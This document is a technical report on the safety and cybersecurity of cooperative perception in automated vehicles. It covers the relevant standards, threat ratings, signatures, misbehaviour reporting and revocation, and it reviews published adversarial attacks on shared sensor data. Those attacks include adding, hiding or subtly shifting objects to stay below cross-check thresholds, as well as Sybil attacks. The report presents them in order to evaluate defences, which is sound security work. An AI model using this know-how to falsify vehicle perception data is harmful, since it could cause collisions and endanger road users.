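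For a first deployment on public roads, the defensible choice is therefore to treat shared detections as hints that can trigger only limited deceleration, and to drive at a speed at which the vehicle can stop using its own sensors alone. An operator who wants shared data to have more influence on driving needs senders with known reliability and a way to detect false senders. A low likelihood of attack does not justify a lower ASIL, because the rating does not take the likelihood of failure into account. An ASIL also does not measure protection against attackers. A sender that meets ASIL D can still transmit false objects if someone takes control of it, and that risk belongs in a separate cybersecurity analysis.

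### Harm when nothing has malfunctioned

Many errors in cooperative perception don't fit ISO 26262 because they occur while every component is working as designed. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which deals with harm caused by a function's limits or by foreseeable misuse. A condition that exposes such a limit is called a triggering condition.

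If the pedestrian at the kerb starts to run just after a report, the next report may not follow for half a second. At 3 m/s, they will have moved 1.5 m by then, perhaps into the ego vehicle's path, while the ego vehicle still places them on the pavement. This can happen when no sensor has failed and the sender has followed the standard. Fog in front of a roadside LiDAR, a one-degree heading error within the positioning system's specification, or a detector that misses wheelchair users could also remove or shift an object in the shared data without any malfunction.

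Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer searches for conditions in which the function could cause harm, estimates that harm, and changes the function where the risk is too high. It might lower the vehicle's speed near parked vehicles, shorten the reporting interval, or restrict the function to junctions with good coverage. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Analysis and targeted tests reduce the known hazardous scenarios, while long test drives, varied simulation and monitoring after release help uncover the unknown ones. Cooperative perception makes the unknown ones harder to find because the vehicle's behaviour also depends on the sensors, software and sensor mounting height of every sender it meets, including models that did not exist when the manufacturer tested the ego vehicle.

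The manufacturer also has to set a target for acceptable residual risk, and such targets are stricter than benchmark scores might suggest. At ten frames a second, an ego vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose that one frame in a million contains a false pedestrian in the vehicle's path, that these errors are independent, and that a single such frame triggers full braking. The vehicle would then brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drove ten hours a day would do so about 360 times a day. Requiring the object to appear in several consecutive frames removes many random errors but delays the vehicle's reaction to real objects. It gives little protection against a misaligned sensor, which repeats the same error in every frame, or against an attacker who deliberately repeats a false detection.

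## Finding out who could send false data, and removing them

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, covers sabotage, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover only faults and limitations. *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of car makers and telecoms companies, recommends ISO/SAE 21434 for assessing the risk of false V2X data. The standard's threat analysis involves identifying what is worth protecting, then working out a risk value for each way of attacking it.

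### A threat analysis of one object list

In the street scene, the asset is the list of objects that the oncoming car sends. It needs integrity, meaning that nobody has falsified it, and availability, meaning that it arrives in time. The analyst then describes the damage that losing either property would cause. For example, if someone removed the pedestrian from the list, the ego vehicle would hold 50 km/h past the van and hit the pedestrian at 29 km/h. This damage is severe, the highest of the standard's four safety ratings (negligible, moderate, major and severe), which correspond to S0 to S3 in ISO 26262.

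The next step is to find the attack paths, such as altering the sender's software, stealing its keys or deceiving its LiDAR, and to estimate how feasible each one is. An example scheme in the standard's annexes gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. An owner who alters the software of their own car might need a month (4 points), expert skills (6), restricted technical information (3) and specialised equipment (4), but has unlimited access to the car (0):

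4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17

Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst finally combines damage and feasibility into a risk from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the method open, but one of its examples is

risk = 1 + I × F

where I is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for negligible to severe damage, and F is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for very low to high feasibility. The owner's attack has a risk of 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. If the ego vehicle uses the list only as a hint, the missing pedestrian causes no additional damage and the risk is 1. The attack is just as easy in both cases. A manufacturer has little control over the skill of attackers, but it can decide how much harm a false list can do.

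Feasibility ratings can also become outdated suddenly. If someone publishes a ready-made tool, the owner no longer needs a month, expertise or inside knowledge. The score drops from 17 to 4, and the risk rises to 5.

### Who could attack, and with what access

The table applies the same method to six kinds of attack. The ratings are illustrative and assume an ego vehicle that relies on the list to rule out a pedestrian behind the van, but slows down when no list arrives.

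| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker can achieve | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | a radio | read messages and resend old ones, but not sign a false list | very low | 1 |
| Owner of a certified car | the car's software or internal network | any false list, from one car | medium | 4 |
| Intruder in a roadside unit | the unit or its operator's network | any false list, to every equipped vehicle that passes | low | 3 |
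| One sender posing as several | a sender and several valid certificates | false lists that seem to confirm each other | low | 3 |
| Person who deceives an honest sensor | a place near the sender | added, removed or shifted objects that an honest car signs | low | 3 |
| Jammer | a transmitter near the vehicles | missing or late data | high | 1 |

An outsider can record a genuine message and send it again later or somewhere else. Receivers can usually detect this from the message's time stamp and position. An outsider with a stolen certificate and its key is far more dangerous. 5GAA notes that a stationary roadside device using them could pose as a moving vehicle.

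The owner of a certified car can send false data by altering its software to change the list of detected objects before the car signs it. This doesn't require stealing anything or breaking any cryptography.

An intruder in a roadside unit gets the same power over many more vehicles. If 500 equipped vehicles pass a junction every hour, a false list could reach 12,000 in a day. The risk formula doesn't account for the number of vehicles reached, so an analyst might reasonably rank the roadside unit above the single car.

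In a Sybil attack, one sender poses as several. Collective perception makes part of this easier, according to ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (TR 103 460, 2020). In a cooperative awareness message (CAM), a vehicle broadcasts its own position and speed, so an attacker needs a separate certificate for each invented car. In a collective perception message (CPM), the attacker can list many invented cars under one certificate. The attacker still needs several certificates to invent independent witnesses. A car that holds 20 valid certificates at once, for privacy reasons, could appear as 20 cars that all report the same pedestrian.

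If someone deceives the sensors of an uncompromised car, the car sends false data as genuine. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of blinding a sensor from a distance, so that real objects disappear from the car's messages. If false satellite signals shift the car's estimated position 3 m sideways, every object it reports shifts too, and a pedestrian on the pavement may seem to be in the road.

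Jamming is easy but can't create a false object. Its risk is low only if the ego vehicle doesn't take a missing list to mean that the road is clear. Otherwise, the damage would be severe and the risk would be 5. Delay is harder to notice because an old list looks normal, but time stamps show its age as long as all clocks are correct. Ansari and colleagues judged that an attack on the shared time source could do great harm but would be hard to carry out, since time servers are usually well protected.

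### What a valid signature proves

Every device has a long-term enrolment credential from a certificate authority. ISO/TC 204, ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems, describes it as proof that the device is legitimate. A car uses this credential to request short-lived pseudonym certificates, which Europe calls authorisation tickets, and signs its everyday messages with those. If it signed them with the enrolment credential, anyone with a receiver could track it. The pseudonym certificates contain a public key and a set of permissions but not the car's identity, and the car switches between them.

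Each public key has a matching private key, which stays in the car. To send a list m, the car computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs that:

s = Sign(private key, hash(m))

The ego vehicle receives m, s and the certificate, and computes

Verify(public key, hash(m), s)

The signature check passes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. If anyone changes a single digit of the pedestrian's position in transit, the hash changes and the check fails.

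The ego vehicle must also check the certificate by following its chain of signatures to a trusted root authority. In Europe, a trust list manager maintains the list of approved authorities, as ISO/TC 204 explains. The certificate must be valid at the current time and place, and it must permit this type of message. Permissions can also cover particular data within a message. These limits prevent an ordinary car from posing as an ambulance to get a green light, an example of misbehaviour in 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024).

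A false list can pass all these checks. If the oncoming car's altered software deletes the pedestrian and then signs the list, the signature is correct because nobody has changed the list since. The same is true if the car's LiDAR is broken. The signature proves that an authorised sender produced the message, but not that the message is accurate. Sending false or misleading data under a valid certificate is called misbehaviour, whether the cause is an attack or an honest fault.

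Ansari and colleagues suggested adding the sender's sensing capabilities to its certificate. At present, a car whose sensors reach 100 m can claim a range of 200 m and report an object at 190 m, and a receiver cannot disprove this on its own. If the certificate gave the range as 100 m, the receiver could reject the object. This would help against false objects beyond the sender's certified range, but not against a false pedestrian 15 m from the sender.

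### Sixteen attacks on collective perception

The same paper contains an early threat assessment of CPMs, based on the ETSI study that preceded the CPM standard. Ansari and colleagues listed 16 attacks and rated each high, medium or low on three criteria: how easily someone could repeat it, how much harm it could do, and how hard it would be to notice. Each attack's overall rating was meant to be the one it received on at least two criteria, or medium if all three differed.

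Their tables rate only one attack as high, in which the sender reports an object at the wrong distance, for example at 100 m when it is at 10 m or 200 m. If the false position is directly in front of another vehicle, that vehicle may react suddenly and cause a collision. The six medium attacks include false reports of free space, lasers aimed at LiDAR and cameras, and interference with satellite positioning. The other nine are low, some because they involve real obstacles, such as mannequins or a truck-sized box on wheels, which a vehicle should avoid anyway.

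The ratings are rough. The paper's text counts two high, six medium and eight low attacks, which doesn't match the tables. It also describes nearly all the attacks as easy to repeat, but only three of the 16 are rated that way in the tables. False free space is rated medium for harm because it would hinder a manoeuvre. That seems too low for a vehicle that holds its speed past the van because a message reports that the space behind the van is empty. The list of attacks is therefore more useful than the scores, and anyone who reuses it should rate the harm again for their own vehicle.

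According to Ansari and colleagues, the defences rely mainly on redundant information, either from other honest senders nearby or from additional sensors on the target vehicle. But when the radio channel is busy, ETSI's design saves capacity by letting senders leave out objects that others are already reporting. In dense traffic, where the most vehicles are available to check a report, this rule can remove the evidence that would expose a false one.

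Ansari and colleagues also pointed out that no standard specified how to detect or report a false CPM. ETSI has since published the CPM standard and a standard for reporting misbehaviour, TS 103 759. The current version of TS 103 759, ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (January 2026), defines report structures for CAMs, event warnings (DENMs) and the basic safety message, the American counterpart of the CAM. It also defines a general structure for observations that a car can't link to a particular application, but none for CPMs.

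ETSI made this omission knowingly. Its 2020 study included a sample report format with an entry for CPMs commented out, and it listed the evidence for false CPMs as an open issue. It is unclear whether ETSI has begun to fill the gap since January. For now, a car that detects a false CPM has no standard way to tell an authority which object was false.

### Following one bad sender

Suppose the oncoming car has altered software and reports a nonexistent pedestrian behind the van. ETSI groups the checks available to the ego vehicle into five classes. The standard gives examples only for CAMs and DENMs, so the CPM column below shows how the same ideas might apply to CPMs.

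| Class | The message conflicts with | Example for a CAM | Possible check for a CPM | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plausible values | speed too high for the type of vehicle | object beyond the sender's stated sensor range | the message |
| 2 | earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | position changes faster than the speed allows | pedestrian jumps 10 m in 0.1 s | two or more messages |
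| 3 | a map or other local knowledge | position is not on a road | pedestrian is inside a building | the message, and map data if required |
| 4 | the receiver's own sensors | position does not match LiDAR or radar | LiDAR shows an empty pavement | the message, and sensor readings if required |
| 5 | other senders, or other types of message | two cars are in the same place | another car with a clear view reports nobody | two or more messages |

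The simplest checks reject only extreme values. CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) proposed treating a passenger car's speed as implausible above 252 km/h, and its acceleration as implausible above 12 m/s². Such limits catch broken equipment and careless attackers, but a false report of a pedestrian standing still on a pavement passes every check in classes 1 to 3.

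The ego vehicle can't check the report against its own sensors in time either, because the van blocks their view. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle covers the 25 m to the reported position in 1.8 s. When it can finally see behind the van, an empty pavement is only weak evidence that the report was false, since a real pedestrian could have walked away. Only another sender with a clear view could contradict the report at once, which is a class 5 check.

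The classes also differ in how reliable their evidence is to an authority. ETSI's 2020 study rated the evidence for four similar levels. Signed messages from the suspect are fully reliable, because the reporter can't have forged them and the authority can repeat the check. Maps and messages from neighbouring vehicles are only partly reliable, because maps may be wrong and the messages may come from a Sybil attacker. Readings from the reporter's own sensors are the least reliable, because the reporter could easily invent them, so a single class 4 report can't establish which of the two cars is sending false data.

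If the ego vehicle reports the oncoming car, it includes the original messages, the checks they failed and any further evidence. It signs the report with its current pseudonym certificate and encrypts it so that only the misbehaviour authority can read it. The authority collects reports from many vehicles and decides what to do about the oncoming car.

The car uploads the report whenever it has a suitable connection, such as a mobile network, a roadside unit, the owner's Wi-Fi, a charging station or the diagnostic port at a garage. ETSI states that reporting "is not a real time process" and that the vehicle does not wait for a decision. The ego vehicle has less than two seconds before it reaches the supposed pedestrian, but the report may not leave the car until days later. Reporting can protect other vehicles in future, but the vehicle under attack has to protect itself immediately.

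Some honest senders will also be reported. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium expected cars to process up to 1,000 CAMs per second. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags one honest message in a million would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. The consortium therefore wanted most checks on movement data to account for the sender's stated accuracy instead of applying fixed limits. ETSI lets each manufacturer decide which observations are worth reporting, and forbids repetitive reports about the same event.

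### From report to revocation

The misbehaviour authority has to establish what happened, how serious it was and which sender was responsible. It may then ask for a software update, stop the supply of new certificates, or revoke some or all of the existing ones. 5GAA adds that doing nothing can be right if receivers easily filter out the false data and a remedy would cost more than the damage. But in 2024 it found that the V2X systems then being deployed had not specified when each response applies. Two cars with the same fault could therefore be treated quite differently.

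Revocation takes two forms. In passive revocation, the authorities put the car on a denylist and refuse it new certificates, but it can use those it already has until they expire. Europe's first certificate policy required only this form and allowed cars to load certificates up to three months ahead, according to ETSI's 2020 study. A tampered car that drives for an hour a day could therefore send validly signed false lists for about 90 hours of driving after the decision to revoke its certificates.

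With active revocation, the authorities send vehicles a certificate revocation list, and the vehicles then reject the car's messages. This is faster, but a vehicle without the latest list still accepts them.

Neither form works well when someone has deceived an honest car's sensors. Ansari and colleagues observed that a detection system could classify the victim as misbehaving for failing to report objects it should have seen. Revocation would then remove an honest car and leave the attacker free to deceive another. A car with a faulty satellite receiver is easier to deal with, but it needs a way back into the system after the repair, which 5GAA lists among the problems still unsolved in 2022.

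Attackers can also abuse the reporting system by submitting false reports, either to get an honest car's certificates revoked or to overload the authority. Both attacks are more effective if one attacker can pose as many reporters. An authority should therefore be reluctant to revoke a certificate based on sensor readings alone, however many reports agree. This caution lets some real attackers stay in the system longer, but revoking too readily would make it easy for attackers to silence honest cars and roadside units.

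### Privacy and repeat offences

Pseudonym certificates stop outsiders from tracking a car, but they also hide repeat offences. If the tampered car misleads ten vehicles under ten certificates, the authority receives ten reports that seem to concern ten different cars. Each report might be the result of a brief sensor fault. The authority can see the pattern only if it knows that all ten reports concern the same car.

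The American design addresses this with two linkage authorities. In simplified form, each of them holds a secret seed for every car and replaces it regularly using a one-way function H:

seed(next period) = H(seed(this period))

Each linkage authority uses its seed to compute a number for every certificate the car receives, and the certificate contains a combination of the two numbers, so neither authority alone can work out which certificates belong to the same car. When the misbehaviour authority has reports of several suspicious messages, it can ask whether they came from the same sender. If they did and the case is serious enough, the car's current seeds go onto the revocation list. Any vehicle can then compute the numbers in the car's remaining certificates and reject those certificates. Because nobody can run H backwards, the seeds do not reveal where the car was in earlier periods.

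5GAA pointed out that this method can't work in Europe, which has no linkage authorities. ETSI's 2026 standard requires a report format that doesn't let the misbehaviour authority connect a pseudonym with a car's long-term identity. Yet the 2020 study found that the authority needs a way to link pseudonyms to the long-term certificate, or an equivalent mechanism, to investigate and to revoke. Both requirements can be met only if another body holds the link and answers limited questions, such as whether two certificates belong to the same car. The 2026 standard's example architecture allows for such queries but doesn't specify them.

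Reporters also need privacy, but no setting gives the best privacy and the best detection at once. If a car changes its pseudonym between two reports and the second refers to the first, the second report shows that both pseudonyms belong to the same car. The 2020 study therefore had cars leave out the reference in that case, although this makes it harder for the authority to recognise two reports from one witness. Likewise, giving each car fewer certificates at a time would limit Sybil attacks but make the car easier to track.

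### Misbehaviour authorities in 2026

It is unclear whether any misbehaviour authority is handling reports from production vehicles in Europe or North America as of late 2026. The certificate systems work. In the United States, several commercial providers were issuing certificates for real deployments by 2024, according to *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), a factsheet from the Department of Transportation's ITS Joint Program Office. But providers can issue certificates without anyone investigating how the holders behave.

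The American pilot system had one central misbehaviour authority, but the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium reported in 2021 that the plan had changed to one authority for each application domain. The role still appears in policy documents. ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy* includes misbehaviour authorities and revocation lists in its summary of the rules for North America, and 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) lists misbehaviour and linkage authorities as separate roles in a model policy. However, 5GAA also found that individual providers' policies were incomplete and that nobody had published a common policy suitable for operating the system in the United States or Canada.

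An earlier study for Transport Canada, which the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium summarised, compared government-led, balanced and industry-led management. It preferred an industry-led partnership with a single authority for the whole system, which would make it easier for different manufacturers' vehicles to work together but give Canada less control.

Europe has a central trust list and a common certificate policy, but according to ETSI's January 2026 standard, the policy's requirements for misbehaviour reporting are still deferred to a future release. In 2021 the CAR 2 CAR consortium planned to make misbehaviour functions optional in its security requirements for vehicle radio units, because the standards were not mature enough. It has since issued a newer version, *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station* (2026), but it is unclear whether the functions are now compulsory.

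Anyone who deploys cooperative perception should ask their certificate provider who receives misbehaviour reports, whether that body accepts reports about CPMs, and how long revocation takes to reach vehicles on the road. Without firm answers, it is safest to assume that a bad sender will keep valid certificates for months and that the ego vehicle will meet it again.

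## Testing detection and driving under attack

An ego vehicle may receive data from the same bad sender for months, and it has to drive safely throughout. Testing the detector alone can't show that it will, because a false box does harm only if the rest of the driving software acts on it. A tracker links boxes across successive frames and estimates each object's speed. A predictor then extends each track a few seconds into the future, and a planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. An error can grow or disappear at each step.

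### Setting the attacker's access and timing

The tester first decides what the attacker controls. One certified car or roadside unit is a sensible minimum. The attacker can put anything into that sender's messages but can't alter anyone else's. Further runs with two or three attackers cover collusion and Sybil attacks.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters most when senders share feature maps. If every car runs the same network, an attacker can study the copy in their own car, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker with query access can only feed inputs to a model and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the false data on a substitute model, intending it to work on the real one too. Someone who falsifies an object list can get a false box into the ego vehicle's merged list without access to the model or a substitute.

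Timing is easy to get wrong. Suppose every car completes a LiDAR sweep every 100 ms. To falsify frame 10, the attacker has to send their data before the ego vehicle merges that frame, but the other cars' data for frame 10 will not have arrived by then. The attacker has only their own sensors and whatever the others sent for frame 9 or earlier. In their 2024 paper on data fabrication, Zhang and colleagues put the time left for calculating false feature maps at

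T − 2t

where T is the length of a LiDAR cycle and t is the transmission delay. With a cycle of 100 ms and a delay of 10 ms, the attacker has 80 ms. A test that gives the attacker everyone's current data, or unlimited time, measures an attack that nobody could carry out on the road.

Simulators can hide delays as well. *SafeCoop* (2025), which tests cars driven by language-model agents in 32 critical scenarios, runs the CARLA simulator in a mode that pauses simulated time until every model has produced its output. Slow perception therefore doesn't affect the simulated driving, whereas a real car would keep moving. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) presents an attack in which the attacker's data slow down the ego vehicle's perception. A tester who doesn't add processing time to the simulation would miss the attack's effect on driving.

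Each scenario needs four runs with the same traffic: one without sharing, one with honest sharing, one with honest sharing plus ordinary delays and position errors, and one with the attack. Comparing the attack run with the run without sharing shows whether the attack leaves the vehicle worse off than it would be with no shared data. Comparing it with the run with ordinary errors shows how much of the harm would have occurred without the attack. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* provides a model for the run with ordinary errors, with online tests on 32 routes under delays and position errors but no attacker.

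### Measuring each stage

The table shows what to record at each stage, with the pedestrian behind the van as the example.

| Stage | What to record | Possible effect of false data |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | whether a box appears at the chosen place, its position error and its confidence | the box is missing, or 1 m too close to the road |
| Tracking | errors in position and speed, and how long a false track lasts | a standing pedestrian seems to be walking |
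| Predicted path | smallest distance between the object's predicted path and the ego vehicle's planned path | the pedestrian seems about to enter the lane |
| Driving | deceleration, time to collision, impact speed, and whether a following car can stop | the vehicle brakes needlessly, or too late |

Time to collision is the time left before an impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

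A car at 50 km/h that is 20.8 m from a stationary obstacle has a time to collision of 1.5 s. It needs 19 m to stop under the earlier assumptions, so it would only just avoid the obstacle.

Recorded sensor data are enough for the first three stages. The fourth needs a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's reaction changes what it perceives next.

### An attack on the whole scene

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) made the first attack on shared feature maps in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. They simulated the LiDAR views of up to seven cars from real driving logs and made one car the attacker. It made small changes to its feature map, which still looked normal, but the changes were chosen to make the ego vehicle's boxes as wrong as possible throughout the scene. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The results below are for an IoU threshold of 0.7.

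| Cars, including the attacker | AP without attack | AP with attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Honest senders dilute the false data, so the attack weakens as more of them take part and strengthens with more attackers. Among four cars, two cooperating attackers reduced AP to 28.3, and three reduced it to 12.1. Tu and colleagues also retrained the detector on data attacked by one car. Its AP was then 90.0 against one attacker but only 75.3 against three. Anyone who hardens a detector this way should therefore test it against more attackers than the training included.

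The attack depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the model. When the attacker used a separately trained copy of the network, AP fell only from 82.2 to 81.3, because two networks can represent the same street with quite different numbers. The attacker could reduce AP to 72.5 by using intercepted feature maps to make the copy's output resemble the original's.

However, Tu and colleagues gave the attacker every car's feature map for the current frame, including the ego vehicle's. A real attacker would receive those maps too late. Their attack saved time by reusing its calculation from one frame to the next, but that doesn't make the other cars' data arrive sooner.

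Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack on another dataset and let it keep this unrealistic advantage. On average, the attack added 56.2 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing against the traffic, and hid 3.6 real objects. AP fell to nearly 1%. But when they chose where to add or remove an object, the attack succeeded in only 21.7% of cases for adding and 14.0% for removing. The attacker therefore had little control over what the ego vehicle would do, and dozens of impossible vehicles are easy to notice.

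### Adding or removing one chosen object

Zhang and colleagues' own attacks each target one location and work within the time limit. For early fusion, the attacker replaces some of their LiDAR points with points that a real laser could have produced. These either depict a car that isn't there or cover a real one with a shape that the detector fails to recognise. For intermediate fusion, the attacker alters only the part of the feature map around the target. In both cases, the attacker prepares the false data from the previous frame and moves them to where the target will be in the next. This restriction has little effect on the attacks' success. In early fusion, removal succeeded in 87.3% of scenarios with the older data and 86.7% with current data.

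The main test used 300 simulated scenarios for adding an object and 300 for removing one. Each scenario had ten frames, three to five cooperating vehicles and a target less than 30 m from the ego vehicle. The first two rows of the table show the earlier untargeted attack for comparison.

| Attack | Goal | Success at the chosen place | Change in AP elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, intermediate fusion | add | 21.7% | −62.8 |
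| Untargeted, intermediate fusion | remove | 14.0% | −61.8 |
| Targeted, early fusion | add | 86.0% | −0.4 |
| Targeted, early fusion | remove | 87.3% | −0.5 |
| Targeted, intermediate fusion | add | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| Targeted, intermediate fusion | remove | 99.3% | −3.9 |
| False box list, late fusion | add | 98.7% | 0 |
| Omission from box list, late fusion | remove | 0.3% | 0 |

Adding an object counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the chosen place at all, and removing one counted only if no box did. The criterion for added objects is generous. Their average IoU with the intended position was 0.55 in early fusion and 0.46 in intermediate fusion, so many false cars were probably a metre or more out of place, though that would often still be close enough to cause braking. For removal in intermediate fusion, the paper's appendix gives 93.0% for what seems to be the same attack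 and doesn't explain the difference.

The attacks with the highest success rates barely changed AP, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured it outside the target area, but including that area would have made little difference. AP gives every object the same weight, so removing one of 20 objects lowers recall by only five percentage points, even if that object is the pedestrian in front of the car. Ordinary position errors lowered AP by five points in Zhao and colleagues' simulation. Testers therefore can't use a fall in AP to judge whether a crash has become more likely, or treat a stable AP as evidence of safety.

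### Why removal failed in late fusion

The last two rows of the table follow from how the ego vehicle merges box lists. It accepts a box that any sender reports, so an attacker can add an object by including it in their list. But leaving a real object out of that list doesn't remove it from the merged result if the ego vehicle or at least one honest sender reports it. The attacker succeeded in only one of the 300 removal scenarios.

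That 0.3% would be misleading for the pedestrian behind the van, whom only the oncoming car can see. If the oncoming car's owner deletes the pedestrian from the list it shares, the removal succeeds every time. A test of object-list sharing needs scenarios in which only one vehicle can see an object, because that is when sharing is most valuable and omission most dangerous.

Even when other vehicles also detect an object, an attacker who can't delete its box can still displace it. In *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang and Mao (2024) tried to shift a vehicle by 1 m in 300 simulated cases. They counted an attempt as successful if the box moved closer to the false position, which happened in 45.4% of cases with early fusion, 87.1% with intermediate fusion and 100% with late fusion. In late fusion, the attacker gives the shifted box a high confidence score,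 so the clean-up step keeps it and deletes the genuine boxes that overlap it. If the ego vehicle never let received boxes replace its own, this would be blocked for the objects it can see itself.

### How robust the attacks are

Ordinary errors did little to stop the attacks on early and intermediate fusion. Delays of one frame and position errors of up to 0.2 m had very little effect. When Zhang and colleagues dropped 10% of the shared data, success fell by 10 to 20% but stayed above 60%. Adding a second attacker raised success by only about 5% in early fusion and 2% in intermediate fusion. The attacks also worked on pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians were the easiest to remove because they return few laser points and the detector's confidence scores for them are low even without an attack.

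A slow network might be a greater obstacle to an attacker. The main calculation for a false feature map took 67 ms on average on a computer installed in a car. With that calculation time and a 100 ms cycle, Zhang and colleagues' formula allows a transmission delay of at most about 16 ms, far below CoSDH's 298 ms in *CooperScene*. An attacker on a network that slow would have to use data several frames old, and it is unclear how often the attack would still succeed. Object lists are small enough to avoid most of this delay, and falsifying them takes almost no calculation.

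### What happened on the Mcity track

Zhang and colleagues also collected data at the Mcity test track. Three Lincoln MKZ cars with LiDAR, satellite positioning and C-V2X radios drove through four scenes: a right turn on green, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction, and a merge from a parking place. Each scene also included one or two ordinary vehicles. Each scene had one attack to add an object and one to remove an object, for a total of eight scenarios. Each recording lasted five seconds.

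The attacks came afterwards, on the recordings. Zhang and colleagues inserted false data, ran the detectors and used Baidu's Apollo driving software to see how an automated car would respond. Across the 400 recorded frames, the results were:

| Fusion | Frames with the object added | Frames with the object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 87% | 79% |
| Intermediate | 92% | 95% |

In the right-turn scene, the attacker was more than 30 m away and could not easily place points in front of the turning car. With early fusion, the attacker instead added a fake moving vehicle whose path would cross the car's. It appeared in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. Success at one location is therefore too narrow a measure, because an attacker can stop a car from a distance by exploiting the planner's traffic rules.

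In the merging scene, the attacker hid a vehicle that was approaching from behind. The early-fusion attack worked for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, when the target was farther from the attacker. By then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision, although no cars collided on the track.

The paper calls these real-world experiments, which is accurate for the sensor data but not for the braking or the collision. Also, if Apollo decides to brake two seconds into a recording, the remaining three seconds still show the view from a car that kept moving. The trial is good evidence that the attacks work on real LiDAR data, but weaker evidence about how an attacked car would behave from start to finish.

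### How a half-metre error grows

A fake car added directly in front of the ego vehicle could obviously conflict with the ego vehicle's own sensor data, so in May 2026 Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested a subtler attack on intermediate fusion. The attacker takes a real vehicle that the ego vehicle can already see and shifts its apparent position by no more than 0.5 m in any frame. This limit keeps the error below the alarm thresholds of cross-checks such as CAD, the defence from the 2024 paper. A "move-in" attack makes a vehicle in the next lane seem to be cutting in, while a "move-out" attack makes a vehicle blocking the ego vehicle's lane seem to be clear of it.

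A simple calculation shows why half a metre can be enough. Suppose a car in the next lane drives straight ahead, but its reported position drifts 0.5 m sideways over three frames, or 0.3 s. Its apparent sideways speed is

0.5 m / 0.3 s = 1.7 m/s

If the predictor extends this movement over two seconds, it places the car 3.3 m further to the side, almost a full lane width. Real trackers smooth out some of the drift. In the 2026 tests, shifts within the limit produced about 1.4 m of accumulated tracking error, which the predictor increased to roughly 3 to 5 m.

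Zhang and Mao measured how much of such an attack's effect remains after each stage, using 46 six-second simulated scenarios. They counted the cases in which the predicted path of the shifted vehicle came within 3 m of the ego vehicle, close enough that the ego vehicle should brake.

| Test condition | Cases within 3 m |
|---|---|
| No attack | 6.5% |
| The predictor receives exactly the positions the attacker wants | 80.4% |
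| The same positions pass through a tracker first | 39.1% |
| Full attack on late fusion, with tracker | 38.3% |
| Full attack on intermediate fusion, with tracker | 26.7% |

The tracker halved the danger. Late fusion left almost all of the remaining danger in place, because the attacker can write the desired position directly into the box list. Intermediate fusion reduced it further, because the attacker can't control the detector's output as precisely. The late-fusion result is more relevant to CPMs, even though most later work concerns feature maps. The 6.5% without an attack also matters, because a tester who left it out would blame the attacker for cases that occur anyway.

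### Results on recorded data in 2026

Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested single frames, with larger shifts of 0.5 to 2 m. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's box had an IoU above 0.5 with the false position. On the simulated OPV2V dataset, the attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases against a fusion network called AttFusion, 94.0% against V2VNet and 93.3% against CoBEVT. On real data from V2X-Real, the success rate was 76.0% against AttFusion. The attacker needed about 36 ms per frame.

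The attack still worked when cars used different networks. Its success rate was 87.5% when the ego vehicle used a different feature-extracting network and an adapter translated between the two, compared with 73.3% when the networks matched. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) also attacks mixed networks, and tests whether attacks prepared on simulated data work on V2X-Real. But it measures the share of vehicles that the detector still finds, not the effect on driving. Its example images from V2X-Real come from frames selected for the largest gap between two of the attacks, so they don't show typical results.

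For the full attack, Zhang, Zhang and Mao used 102 cases from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, and attacked three frames per case. The attacker always knew the detector but had one of three levels of access to the path predictor. With white-box access, the attacker could calculate exactly how a shift would change the prediction. With query access, the attacker had to estimate this by trying small changes. In the transfer attack, the attacker prepared the shifts on one predictor, GRIP++, while the ego vehicle used another, Trajectron++. The table gives the share of cases in which the predicted path entered the danger zone, again less than 3 m from the ego vehicle.

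| Fusion network and data | White-box | Query access | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

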